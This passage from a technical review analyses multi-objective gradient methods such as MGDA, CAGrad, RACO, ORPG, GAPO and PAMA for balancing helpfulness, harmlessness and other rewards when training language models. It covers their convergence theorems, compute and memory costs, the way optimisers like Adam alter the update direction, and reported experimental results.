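| Plain MGDA | (0.31, 0.46) | −0.31η | −0.31η |

The ball contains directions up to arcsin(c) away from g_0, which is 24 degrees for c = 0.4 and 30 degrees for c = 0.5. The nearest directions that don't raise the helpfulness loss are 27 degrees away, so c = 0.4 is too small and c = 0.5 is large enough. If two gradients of different lengths are almost opposed, the required angle approaches 90 degrees and c has to be close to 1.

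Liu, Liu and colleagues proved that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss L_0. Because v stays within c‖g_0‖ of g_0, a step with a small enough learning rate lowers L_0 by at least

½η(1 − c²)‖g_0‖²

If L_0 has a lower bound, its decreases must tend to zero, and so must ‖g_0‖. A larger c reduces the guaranteed decrease, which at c = 0.9 is about a fifth of its value at c = 0. For c of 1 or more, the proof fails, and the method, like MGDA, may stop at Pareto stationary points that are not stationary for the average.

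CAGrad thus ends at the same kind of point as equal weights. If it reaches the front at a different kind of point, it moves along the front and lets a loss rise. On the way, it protects the reward that is improving more slowly, as far as the radius allows. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that g_0 could also be the gradient of another objective that the user specifies, but leave this for later work.

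### RACO: clipping the correction

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* explores this possibility for language models with a method called RACO. RACO uses direct preference optimisation, so it needs no reward models or freshly sampled responses. Each objective has its own labels for which response in a pair is better. In 60% of the pairs in the paper's summarisation data, the better summary was also the longer one, so it was worse on conciseness.

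Given user weights w_i that sum to one, each training step runs as follows:

1. Compute a gradient g_i for each objective on a batch of pairs.
2. Form the weighted gradient g_0 = Σ w_i g_i.
3. Find the CAGrad weights λ_i for this g_0.
4. Replace each λ_i with the smaller of λ_i and w_i.
5. Add up the g_i with the clipped weights to get a vector g̃, and set v = g_0 + c‖g_0‖ g̃/‖g̃‖, or v = g_0 if g̃ is zero.
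6. Update the parameters, θ ← θ − ηv.

With two objectives, line 3 has a closed-form solution. The program solves a quadratic equation and compares its roots between 0 and 1 with the two endpoints.

Line 4, which is new, clips each objective's correction weight so that it can't exceed the user's weight for that objective. A user who gives conciseness a weight of 0.2 accepts slow progress on it. Without clipping, CAGrad may still give conciseness most of the correction, because it prioritizes the loss that improves least, which is often the one with the low user weight.

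The convergence theorem covers losses with smoothly changing gradients, c below 1 and a small enough learning rate. It states that any limit point of the training run is a stationary point of the user's weighted loss L_w = Σ w_i L_i, and therefore also Pareto stationary. After T steps, the smallest ‖∇L_w‖² so far is at most

2L_w(θ_0) / ( η(1 − c²)T )

The proof holds for any correction of length at most c‖g_0‖, in any direction, and the bound is tightest when c = 0, which is plain training on the weighted sum. The proof shows that the correction does no lasting damage, but gives no reason to expect it to help. It also assumes exact gradients. The paper says it has no theorem for random batches, and such a theorem would need to account for how noise affects the clipping.

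A second theorem shows that clipping speeds up training with two objectives. The direction of the correction depends only on the ratio λ_1/λ_2, and it is closest to g_0 when this ratio equals w_1/w_2. If λ_1 is above w_1, then λ_2 must be below w_2, so the ratio is above w_1/w_2. Clipping λ_1 to w_1 lowers the ratio to w_1/λ_2, which is still above w_1/w_2 but closer to it. The corrected step is then better aligned with g_0, so the guaranteed decrease in L_w is larger.

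By this standard, though, the best correction would point along g_0, which is the same as training on the weighted sum with a larger step. Clipping makes faster progress on L_w by giving up some of the protection that CAGrad provides. It also has no effect when all the correction weight is on one objective, as in the worked example, because shrinking a single gradient doesn't change its direction.

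The paper's appendix illustrates the trade-off with two prompts, two objectives that disagree on both, and user weights of 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad gives the first objective a correction weight of 0.69, which clipping cuts to 0.05.

| Method | L_1 after 1 step | L_2 after 1 step | L_w after 1 step | L_w after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
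| CAGrad | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Clipped CAGrad | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Only unclipped CAGrad lowers both losses on the first step. The clipped version raises L_1 even more than the weighted sum does. It lowers L_w fastest at first, but after 100 steps the weighted sum has the lower L_w. RACO therefore doesn't guarantee that every loss falls, and a user who cares about the 5% objective may prefer the version without clipping.

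### ORPG: separate rules for agreement and conflict

In ORPG, from Fang and colleagues, a developer states only whether two rewards have equal priority or one has priority over the other, without giving numerical preferences.

When the gradients are compatible (g_1·g_2 ≥ 0), their sum already lowers both losses, but the longer gradient dominates it. ORPG reduces this dominance in three steps. It first builds a reference vector from the two unit gradients, multiplied by ‖g_1‖^q and ‖g_2‖^q for some q between 0 and 1, and scales the result to the length of g_1 + g_2. It then mixes this reference with the sum, giving the reference a share of α = α_max cos φ, where the developer sets α_max between 0 and 1. Finally, it rescales the mixture to the length of the sum. Fang and colleagues show that, among vectors of this length, the result minimises a weighted total of the squared distances to the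 sum and to the reference.

If the helpfulness gradient is (1, 0) and the harmlessness gradient is (2.4, 3.2), the harmlessness gradient is four times as long and cos φ = 0.6. With q = ½, the reference reduces the ratio of lengths from four to two. With α_max = 1, the update is (3.63, 2.93), while the plain sum is (3.4, 3.2). Compared with the plain sum, helpfulness improves 7% faster and harmlessness 2% more slowly. Both losses always fall under this rule because the update is a positive combination of two gradients that don't conflict.

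When two objectives have equal priority and their gradients conflict, ORPG uses PCGrad's projection, which lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In that case, the update is zero, so ORPG, like MGDA, can stop at an arbitrary Pareto stationary point.

If one reward has priority, ORPG leaves its gradient g_p intact and removes the conflicting part of the secondary gradient g_a:

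v = g_p + g_a − (g_a·g_p / ‖g_p‖²) g_p

The primary loss then falls by η‖g_p‖², as much as if the secondary reward didn't exist. The secondary loss may rise, because g_p still opposes it. In the worked example, giving harmlessness priority produces v = (−1.5, 2.5), which lowers the harmlessness loss by 8η and raises the helpfulness loss by 1.5η. With helpfulness first, v = (1, 2), and the losses fall by η for helpfulness and 2η for harmlessness. The secondary loss falls only if

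‖g_a‖ sin² φ > ‖g_p‖ |cos φ|

so a long primary gradient tends to override the secondary reward.

Fang and colleagues use the one-sided rule in mathematics, where a correct answer matters more than a short one. They also build this priority into the advantages by comparing length only among correct responses and giving wrong ones a length advantage of zero. If the two gradients are exactly opposed, the update is g_p alone, and training continues to improve correctness even if responses get longer.

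### Changing the reward weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues keep a weighted sum but change its weights as training proceeds. Their main method is for developers who have no stated preferences. At each step it computes an influence score for every reward,

I_i = g_i · Σ_k g_k

and multiplies the weight w_i by exp(τI_i), where τ is a step size, before rescaling the weights to sum to one. The policy then trains on the reward Σ w_i r_i. The score is ‖g_i‖² plus the inner products of g_i with the other gradients, so weight moves to rewards with long gradients and to rewards whose improvement helps the others. The reasoning is that such rewards have the most left to gain.

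This is nearly the reverse of MGDA, which favors short gradients. It can make a conflict worse, and it does not guarantee that every loss falls. In the worked example, the scores are −1 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, and a step with equal weights raises the helpfulness loss by 0.5η. With τ = 0.1, one update changes the weights to 0.33 and 0.67, and the next step raises that loss by η if the gradients stay the same.

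The accompanying theorem bounds the ratio between any two weights if the step sizes τ have a finite sum. This prevents any weight from collapsing to zero, but the bound is loose. With three rewards, gradient norms of at most 1 and step sizes that add up to 1, the bound still allows one weight to grow to about 400 times another. The theorem doesn't show that the policy approaches the Pareto front.

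The derivation also assumes that the gradient of the combined reward is the weighted sum of the separate gradients. This is true for REINFORCE but not when clipping takes effect, so Lu, Wang and colleagues set the clipping limits high enough to have practically no effect. They also leave the KL penalty out of the rewards. The assumption also fails when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward, because that standard deviation changes with the weights.

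For developers who do have preferences, a second method keeps the user's weights fixed and multiplies the whole combined reward by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

Here ΔHV measures how much the latest model adds, on validation data, to the region of reward combinations that earlier models dominate. The multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 2, so training takes larger steps after a model that extends the front. Every response in the batch gets the same multiplier. With REINFORCE, this changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so each loss rises or falls just as it would under the fixed weighted sum. With GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the multiplier almost entirely.

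## Memory, cost and optimiser effects in large models

MGDA, GAPO, CAGrad and ORPG all compare the gradients of the separate rewards, whereas training on a weighted sum needs only one gradient. To save memory and computation, researchers have approximated the gradients, but most of the approximations no longer guarantee that every loss falls. The optimiser that applies the update can also break this guarantee.

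### What a separate gradient costs

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the responses through the model, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the parameters. All the rewards can share a forward pass because they score the same responses, but each needs its own backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so m rewards take the equivalent of 1 + 2m forward passes instead of 3. That is 1.7 times as much arithmetic for two rewards and 2.3 times as much for three. The computation needed to generate the responses doesn't change.

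Memory grows with the number of rewards too. At 16 bits per entry, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, and three take 42 GB. Ordinary training with the Adam optimiser uses about 112 GB for the weights, one gradient and Adam's 32-bit optimiser state, so the two extra gradients add 28 GB, or a quarter. Dividing them among eight GPUs adds 3.5 GB to each.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this overhead trivial. It freezes the model, adds the product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, the two thin matrices have about 0.5 million entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original. The table assumes adapters of this size on two matrices in each of 32 layers.

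| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 7 billion | 33.6 million |
| One gradient at 16 bits | 14 GB | 0.07 GB |
| Three gradients | 42 GB | 0.2 GB |

MGDA's guarantee holds in full when only an adapter is trained, because the frozen parameters don't move. But the adapter may reach a Pareto stationary point where full fine-tuning could still improve every reward.

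A program can also save memory by running the backward passes side by side. At each layer, it adds that layer's contribution to every inner product and then discards the layer's gradients. Once it has the weights λ_i, it holds them fixed and runs one more backward pass on Σ λ_i L_i to get v. This works only if the whole batch fits in one pass. Li and colleagues accumulated gradients over eight smaller batches for each update, so the inner products include terms that pair gradients from different small batches.

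Finding the weights takes very little computation compared with training. With three rewards, the six inner products in the Gram matrix have 7 billion terms each and take about 84 billion operations. Training on a single token takes about six operations per parameter, or 42 billion. Computing the Gram matrix therefore takes about as many operations as training on two tokens, and the Frank–Wolfe steps take far fewer. The program should add up the inner products in 32-bit precision even if it stores the gradients in 16-bit. In the common bfloat16 format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a long sum stops growing.

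In a complete ORPG run, Fang and colleagues trained all the parameters of a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100 steps. This took 21.9 hours on eight H200 GPUs, or 175 GPU-hours. An average step took 789 seconds, including 474 for updating the policy and 211 for generating responses. Each step included eight updates, and each update computed separate gradients for the two rewards and the KL penalty. Combining the reward gradients took only three inner products and a weighted sum.

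Fang and colleagues give no timing for the same run with a single gradient. If the three backward passes shared one forward pass, they needed 7 units of computation, compared with 3 for a single gradient. A single-gradient run might then have spent about 203 seconds per step on updates and 518 seconds per step in total, so separate gradients would have made the run about 50% longer. This estimate is rough because the recorded update time also includes communication between GPUs.

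### Gradients from the last layer only

To save memory, Li and colleagues computed GAPO's weights from the gradients of the policy's last layer. If the last layer here means the output matrix of Mistral-7B, it has 131 million parameters, less than 2% of the model's total. This can also save time, because a backward pass reaches the last layer first. The program can stop there for each reward and run only one complete backward pass, on the weighted loss.

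These weights guarantee progress only in the last layer. Let a_i be the last layer's part of g_i, and b_i the rest. If the program applies the weights to the whole model, then

g_i·v = a_i·Σ λ_j a_j + b_i·Σ λ_j b_j

For plain MGDA, the minimum-norm problem keeps the first term positive, but the second can be negative and larger in magnitude. Suppose the last layer has the gradients of the worked example, (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−2, 2) for harmlessness, and the rest of the model is a single parameter with slopes of 2 and −2 respectively. The last-layer gradients give weights of 10/13 and 3/13, as before. A step lowers the helpfulness loss by 2.46η and raises the harmlessness loss by 1.85η. The full gradients would give weights of 18/29 and 11/29, and both losses would fall by 0.83η.

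GAPO has the same problem, and the gradient norms it divides by also come only from the last layer. Li and colleagues proved common descent for full gradients, so their theorem doesn't cover their reported training runs.

*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* solves a separate minimum-norm problem for each block of parameters, which is a safer way to save memory. If the backward passes run side by side, the program can combine each block's gradients as they arrive and then discard them. In the example, the single parameter wouldn't move, because its two slopes are exactly opposed. Both losses would still fall by 0.31η, less than with full gradients.

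### MGDA-UB: gradients of a shared representation

Sener and Koltun designed a shortcut called MGDA-UB, for "upper bound". It suits networks in which a large shared part turns the input into a representation Z, and a smaller head for each task works from Z. Let z_i be the gradient of L_i with respect to Z, and let J be the Jacobian, the table of slopes of Z with respect to the shared parameters. The chain rule gives g_i = Jᵀz_i, and therefore

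‖Σ λ_i g_i‖ ≤ ‖J‖ ‖Σ λ_i z_i‖

The factor ‖J‖ doesn't depend on the weights λ_i, so MGDA-UB drops it and chooses the λ_i that minimise ‖Σ λ_i z_i‖. Each z_i requires a backward pass through only task i's head. One backward pass through the shared part then gives the update.

With 40 attributes to recognise in photographs of faces, each as a separate task, the shortcut reduced training time from 429.9 hours to 16.1, which Sener and Koltun describe as a 25-fold speed-up. The average error fell from 8.33% to 8.25%. With three tasks on street scenes, training time fell by 40%. The rule of 1 + 2m units predicts a 27-fold speed-up for 40 tasks, close to the measured value. For a language model with two rewards, the same rule predicts a speed-up of at most about 1.7 times, and only in the part of each step that updates the policy.

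Theorem 1 in Sener and Koltun states that if J has full rank, the resulting point is either Pareto stationary or the update lowers every loss. The part about stationary points is correct, because with full rank Σ λ_i z_i is zero exactly when Σ λ_i g_i is zero. The part about descent is wrong. Writing u = Σ λ_i z_i, the rate at which loss i falls is

g_i·v = z_iᵀ (JJᵀ) u

The proof needs this to be non-negative for every i. It drops JJᵀ on the grounds that the matrix is positive definite, leaving z_i·u ≥ 0, which follows from the minimum-norm problem. But a positive definite matrix guarantees a positive result only when the same vector is on both sides. With two different vectors, the result can be negative even if their ordinary inner product is positive.

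For a counterexample, let the representation gradients be z_1 = (1, 0) and z_2 = (−2, 2), and let J be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and √0.5, which has full rank. MGDA-UB chooses weights of 10/13 and 3/13, so u = (4/13, 6/13). The matrix JJᵀ has diagonal entries 1 and 0.5, which gives

g_1·v = 4/13

g_2·v = −8/13 + 6/13 = −2/13

The step raises the second loss by 2η/13. Exact MGDA uses the parameter gradients (1, 0) and (−2, √2), assigns them weights of 8/11 and 3/11, and lowers both losses by 2η/11.

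The full-rank condition can also fail in language models. A policy trained on several rewards has no separate heads, so a natural choice for Z is the final hidden state of every token. J can have full rank only if Z has no more entries than there are trainable parameters. At 4,096 entries per token, Z reaches this limit for the adapter in the table at 8,192 tokens, or 16 responses of 512 tokens.

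### PAMA: a closed form for the weights

PAMA, the method of *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, finds the weights from the advantages, without reward gradients. It first changes PPO by setting every negative advantage to zero, a variant called Noon PPO, for "no negative". Training then makes good responses more likely but never directly makes bad ones less likely.

For one token, every reward's gradient is the same vector multiplied by a number, which is proportional to the advantage A_i, or zero if PPO clips the token. Like the paper's MGDA baseline, PAMA ignores the vector and works with the advantages alone. It solves

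minimise ( Σ λ_i A_i )² over non-negative weights that sum to one

The weighted averages of several numbers fill the interval from the smallest to the largest, so the solution is the point of that interval nearest zero. Since no advantage is negative, this point is the smallest advantage. In effect, PAMA replaces the rewards' advantages with a single one,

A = max( 0, min_i A_i )

and runs PPO with it. Training therefore reinforces a response only if it scores above the baseline on every reward.

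This rule can raise one of the losses. In the earlier group of four responses to a partly dangerous request, only the partial answer had positive advantages for both helpfulness and harmlessness, at +1 each. Its score vector is (2, −2), so PAMA's update vector is −¼(2, −2) = (−0.5, 0.5). The step lowers the harmlessness loss by 2η but raises the helpfulness loss by 0.5η, because making the partial answer more likely makes the full answer, which was the most helpful, less likely.

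PAMA can also stop when the rewards agree completely. Suppose three responses have advantages of (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1) for the two rewards, and score vectors of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−2, 0). Both reward gradients are then (−1, 0), so one step would improve both rewards. But PAMA makes no update, because no response has two positive advantages.

According to the paper's convergence theorem, PAMA reaches a Pareto stationary point if gradients change at most κ times as fast as the parameters, the learning rate is at most 2/κ, and rewards are bounded. The proof also treats the policy as a single probability, which makes every reward's gradient a multiple of the same vector. With non-negative advantages, such gradients can't conflict, so the proof doesn't cover the conflicts that MGDA is designed to resolve. Even in that setting, the proof doesn't establish that the gradients shrink to zero,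 because it bounds the decrease in a loss by a multiple of A_i − min_j A_j, which is zero for the reward with the smallest advantage and may be close to zero for the others.

PAMA's main claimed advantage is that it reduces the number of operations from O(n²d) to O(n), where n is the number of rewards and d the number of parameters. Computing the Gram matrix takes O(n²d) operations, while finding the smallest of n numbers takes O(n). For n = 10 and d = 10¹⁰, the paper compares 10¹² operations with 10 and calls methods such as MGDA infeasible. But training such a model on just 17 tokens also takes about 10¹² operations. PAMA also still needs a full backward pass, and the computation for that depends on d.

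PAMA's real saving is that it needs one backward pass and one stored gradient instead of n of each. Gradient memory was hardly an obstacle in the paper's largest experiment, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two rewards with a rank-64 adapter. Two separate gradients would take about 0.13 GB of the GPU's 48 GB if the adapter was like the one in the table.

### What Adam does to the direction

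MGDA's guarantee applies to a step along −v, but most language-model training passes v to Adam, which changes the step's direction. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the corresponding entry of v and of that entry's square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. In the first update, this turns every non-zero entry into 1 or −1.

In the worked example, Adam's first step changes v = (4/13, 6/13) to (1, 1). The inner product of (1, 1) with the helpfulness gradient (1, 0) is 1, but with the harmlessness gradient (−2, 2) it is zero, so the step does not improve harmlessness to first order. If the harmlessness gradient were (−2.2, 2), Adam's first step would still be (1, 1), and it would raise the harmlessness loss by 0.2η.

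The algebra is the same as in the failed proof for MGDA-UB. Adam multiplies v by a diagonal matrix D with positive entries, and g_i·Dv can be negative even when g_i·v is positive. To restore the guarantee, the program can take D into account when it chooses the weights, by using g_iᵀDg_j as the entries of the Gram matrix. The solution then satisfies

g_i·Dv ≥ vᵀDv for every i

If D multiplies the two coordinates by 3 and 2, the weights in the example become 26/35 and 9/35. The step is Dv = (24/35, 36/35), and both losses fall by 0.69η. The program has to fix D before it solves for the weights, for example by using Adam's averages from the previous update.

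Adam's step size also depends little on the length of v. Multiplying every v by ten multiplies both the running average and the square root by ten, so the step stays the same. With plain gradient steps, MGDA slows down near a Pareto stationary point because v becomes short. With Adam, the steps stay about the same size if v shrinks slowly compared with the averaging window for past squares, which is about 1,000 updates at the usual decay rate of 0.999.

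Fang and colleagues note that ORPG's guarantee about the priority reward also applies only to the combined gradient, before the KL penalty and the optimiser. Their program limits the length of the total gradient to 1 and then applies AdamW, a version of Adam that also pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. Limiting the length doesn't change the direction of the update, but the KL penalty and AdamW can.

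### Momentum and finite steps

Adam's average of past entries is a form of momentum, which reduces noise but mixes in directions computed for earlier versions of the model. Suppose the average of past update vectors is (1, 0.5), the current v is (4/13, 6/13), and each update keeps 90% of the old average. The new average is about (0.93, 0.50), and subtracting η times this average from the parameters raises the harmlessness loss by 0.87η. If the gradients stay the same, this loss starts to fall only at the 14th update.

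MoCo avoids stale weights by averaging each reward's gradient separately. Averaging only the combined gradient takes less memory, and some evidence suggests it is good enough. Chayti and colleagues trained a small network to recognise two overlapping digits, and it reached 90.5% accuracy with momentum on the combined gradient, 90.2% with momentum on each gradient and 81.7% without momentum. They kept the other settings fixed, so retuning the run without momentum might narrow the gap.

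The guarantee also requires a step small enough for curvature to be negligible. In Adam's first update, every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by the learning rate. In Fang and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness runs, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and four billion parameters, the first step could therefore be about 0.13 long, however short v was. For the step η(1, 1) in the example, curvature can increase each loss by as much as Cη². Helpfulness still improves if η is below 1/C. Harmlessness has no first-order gain to offset this increase, so it may get worse at any learning rate.

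A program that still holds the reward gradients can check the optimiser's actual step. If Δ is the change in the parameters and g_i is the gradient of loss i, a positive g_i·Δ means the step raises that loss to first order. Unlike a check on v alone, this check includes the combined effect of Adam, momentum and weight decay. It can't detect the effect of curvature, and sampling noise affects it as much as it affects the gradient weights.

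### Common directions under other norms

Another approach is to build the optimiser's geometry into the problem that determines the step. Fliege and Svaiter penalised the step d by half its squared length, ½‖d‖². Limiting the largest change in any single parameter instead leads to sign steps like Adam's first one. The best weights for the reward gradients then minimise the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, the weighted sum of those gradients, rather than its length.

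In the worked example, v = (3λ − 2, 2 − 2λ), and this sum is smallest at λ = 2/3, where v = (0, 2/3). Because the first coordinate of v is zero, its sign doesn't determine the first coordinate of the step. Setting that coordinate to zero gives the step (0, 1), which leaves the helpfulness loss unchanged. The best step is (2/3, 1), which lowers both losses by 2η/3.

Chayti and colleagues give an example in which the usual rule, that zero has sign zero, makes one loss worse. For the gradients (2, −1) and (−2, 3), equal weights are optimal and give v = (0, 1). A step against (0, 1) raises the first loss by η, whereas a step against (1, 1) would lower both by η. They prove that every loss improves at the best possible rate if the quantity being minimised is differentiable at v. A sum of absolute values isn't differentiable where an entry is zero, and in both examples the optimal v has a zero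 entry. Their method still converges to Pareto stationary points on average, but an individual step may raise a loss.

*MOON* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Muon, an optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches vectors along different perpendicular directions. Muon keeps the directions of the gradient matrix but sets every non-zero singular value to 1. Using ordinary MGDA weights with Muon has the same flaw as using them with Adam. If the two gradients in the worked example are written as diagonal matrices, Muon turns the combined gradient into the identity matrix, and harmlessness gains nothing.

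MOON instead chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the singular values of the combined gradient. The proof that Muon's step is then optimal requires every singular value to be nonzero. In the diagonal example, the best weights make one of them zero, so the proof doesn't apply.

In practice, MOON approximates the weights instead of solving for them exactly. It keeps a score for each objective, starting from zero, and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function. After each step, it lowers each objective's score in proportion to how much the step helps that objective. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average sum of singular values, at the best weights for each step, shrinks as 1/√T after T steps with exact gradients, and as 1/T^(1/4) with noisy ones. However, the exact-gradient theorem sets the rate at which the scores change so low that, with two objectives, neither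 score can move by more than ½ during the run. The weights therefore stay between 0.27 and 0.73, which excludes the weight of 10/13 (about 0.77) that plain MGDA needs in the worked example.

Chayti and colleagues compared the methods on the task with overlapping digits, averaging three runs. MGDA followed by Muon reached 85.5%, MOON 87.5% and a plain sum of the losses with Muon 87.8%. Their method, which uses the same matrix geometry as MOON, reached 90.5%. They selected its settings on separate validation data, and its implementation also differs from MOON's in how it handles momentum and updates the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry.

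## What the experiments found

Few language-model experiments have tested plain MGDA. Jafari and colleagues used it in 2024 to train a small network that writes prompts, and Li and colleagues used it in 2025 to fine-tune a model with seven billion parameters. Most later studies test variants of MGDA or competing methods. Nearly all the scores come from reward models or another language model acting as a judge.

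### Plain MGDA

Jafari and colleagues compared MGDA with three methods that combine several rewards into a single number. The first averages the rewards. The second multiplies them, which favors outputs that do reasonably well on every reward. With rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, raising the lower by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the product, while raising the higher by 0.1 adds 0.02. The third uses the hypervolume, which is the size of the region of reward combinations that a prompt's outputs dominate. The table gives averages over three random seeds. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

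| Task | Method | Content | Style or BLEU | Sentiment | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean style | Average | 19.56 | 79.25 | 38.28 | 30.91 |
| | Product | 34.58 | 57.78 | 35.11 | 36.04 |
| | Hypervolume | 25.39 | 67.91 | 38.76 | 32.44 |
| | MGDA | 22.37 | 66.51 | 38.11 | 31.16 |
| German to English | Average | 32.07 | 32.00 | 46.36 | 65.48 |
| | Product | 32.95 | 31.70 | 46.47 | 65.98 |
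| | Hypervolume | 31.18 | 30.51 | 48.69 | 63.21 |
| | MGDA | 31.46 | 31.85 | 46.03 | 62.87 |

On style transfer, averaging the rewards produced very Shakespearean text that kept little of the original content. MGDA scored about 13 points lower than averaging on style and 3 points higher on content, so its product score was hardly any better. The hypervolume method beat MGDA on all three rewards. On translation, the simple average beat MGDA on all three rewards, but only by 0.15 to 0.61 points, and with three seeds those differences could be due to chance.

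These results don't contradict the theory, which doesn't predict where training ends. The gradients were probably also noisy, because every step used a single input sentence. The choice of checkpoints also affected the ranking, because Jafari and colleagues reported each method's checkpoint with the highest product score, which helps the method that trains on that score. But MGDA also had the lowest average reward on both tasks, so the choice of measure doesn't explain its poor results. Every run took 20 to 24 hours, so computation was roughly equal.

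Li and colleagues tested MGDA on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with PPO on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored the models on about 8,200 held-out prompts from the same dataset and about 8,550 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which they did not use for fine-tuning. The baselines included Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, and Fast RL, which starts with equal reward weights and adjusts them during training.

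| Method | PKU helpful | PKU harmless | PKU average | HH helpful | HH harmless | HH average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.06 | 5.75 | 5.25 | 5.50 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 3.42 | 7.62 | 5.70 | 6.66 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 6.50 | 12.37 | 8.54 | 10.45 |
| Plain MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 6.64 | 10.90 | 8.22 | 9.56 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 | 12.56 | 9.82 | 11.19 |
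| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 7.24 | 12.87 | 9.58 | 11.23 |

MGDA raised both rewards on both datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness rose by 5.01 and harmlessness by 4.16, close to the equal improvement the theory predicts. However, Fast RL's gains, 4.60 and 4.30, were even closer to equal, so the balance in MGDA's gains is weak evidence that the theory explains them. The theory also doesn't strictly apply, because Li and colleagues computed the weights from last-layer gradients only.

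Compared with Fast RL, which needs only one combined reward and one gradient, MGDA was slightly more helpful and slightly less harmless on PKU-SafeRLHF, and worse on both rewards on HH-RLHF. Li and colleagues report one score per method, without the spread across repeated runs, so small differences such as 6.64 against 6.50 mean little. Safe RLHF scored low on harmlessness because the starting model already nearly met the limit on harm, so the algorithm quickly lowered the weight on harmlessness.

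### Does rescaling the gradients help?

GAPO, which divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p, beat plain MGDA on both rewards and both datasets. With p = 1, the share of harmless responses rose from 79.6% to 83.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 84.0% to 89.5% on HH-RLHF.

Because these scores come from the reward models used in training, Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare each policy's responses with those of the starting model. They tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GAPO with p = 1 beat Safe RLHF and was competitive with the models trained on one reward. It also did much better than GAPO with p = 2, although the reward models had rated the two versions about equally on HH-RLHF. Both prompt sets are small, and with 83 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about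 5.5 percentage points.

A high helpfulness score does not guarantee a correct answer. In one sample prompt from the paper, the user asks for the area of a 20-sided die, and none of the seven models answers correctly. Plain MGDA treats the die as a flat polygon with 20 sides. GAPO with p = 1 correctly adds up the areas of 20 triangles but makes an arithmetic error, giving 43.3 square inches for a die with one-inch edges instead of 8.7.

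If the program used the faulty update printed in the paper's appendix, the scores for p = 1 actually come from an equally weighted sum of the two losses.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues directly compared the corrected version of this method, MGDA-Normalised, with equal weights. They trained on preference pairs from UltraFeedback rather than by reinforcement learning. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and every response is rated separately for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. For each quality, they made a preference pair from any two responses with different ratings. They trained Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B for one pass through the data. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' responses with the best-rated response in the dataset. The table gives the net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

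| Method | Gemma-2-2b | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| Ratings added up before making pairs | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Equal weights on the four losses | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| GroupDRO | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Normalised was slightly worse than equal weights on Gemma and tied with them on Qwen, so scaling every gradient to the same length did not help here. MGDA-Decoupled, which divides by the loss, had the highest net win rate on both models. Its gain of 2.3 points (before rounding) over the starting model on Gemma was the only significant improvement on that model.

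MGDA-Decoupled's lead over equal weights was only 1.2 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested for significance against the starting model, not against equal weights. On Gemma, GroupDRO's gain of 1.5 points over the starting model was not significant, so MGDA-Decoupled's 1.2-point lead probably isn't either. MGDA-Decoupled also beat equal weights on each of the four qualities for both models, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues take this as a sign that it came closer to the Pareto front. But each model's four scores come from the same training run, so one lucky run could raise them all.

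Neither language model was trained with plain MGDA, which appears only in the two-parameter test. The results therefore don't show whether dividing by the loss improves on the original algorithm. UltraFeedback is also a mild test of conflict between objectives, as the paper acknowledges. Honesty and truthfulness overlap, the four sets of pairs come from the same responses, and the training loss pulls all the objectives towards the same reference model. The paper predicts larger gains where objectives are fundamentally opposed.

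### Following a user's weights

A developer who wants a range of trade-offs can train one model for each setting of the weights and compare the resulting fronts. This tests a weighted sum more fairly than a single run does, because it shows the results other weights give.

Li and colleagues tested helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They compared P-GAPO, which applies the user's weights to gradients of equal length, with a weighted sum of the rewards. P-GAPO was usually better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Both beat Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of two models, each trained on one reward.

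Scaling the gradients to equal length changes the effective weights, so P-GAPO with a weight of 0.4 may behave like a weighted sum with a different weight. Each method's front has only four points, with large gaps between them. Testing more weights might show that the weighted sum can also reach P-GAPO's best results.

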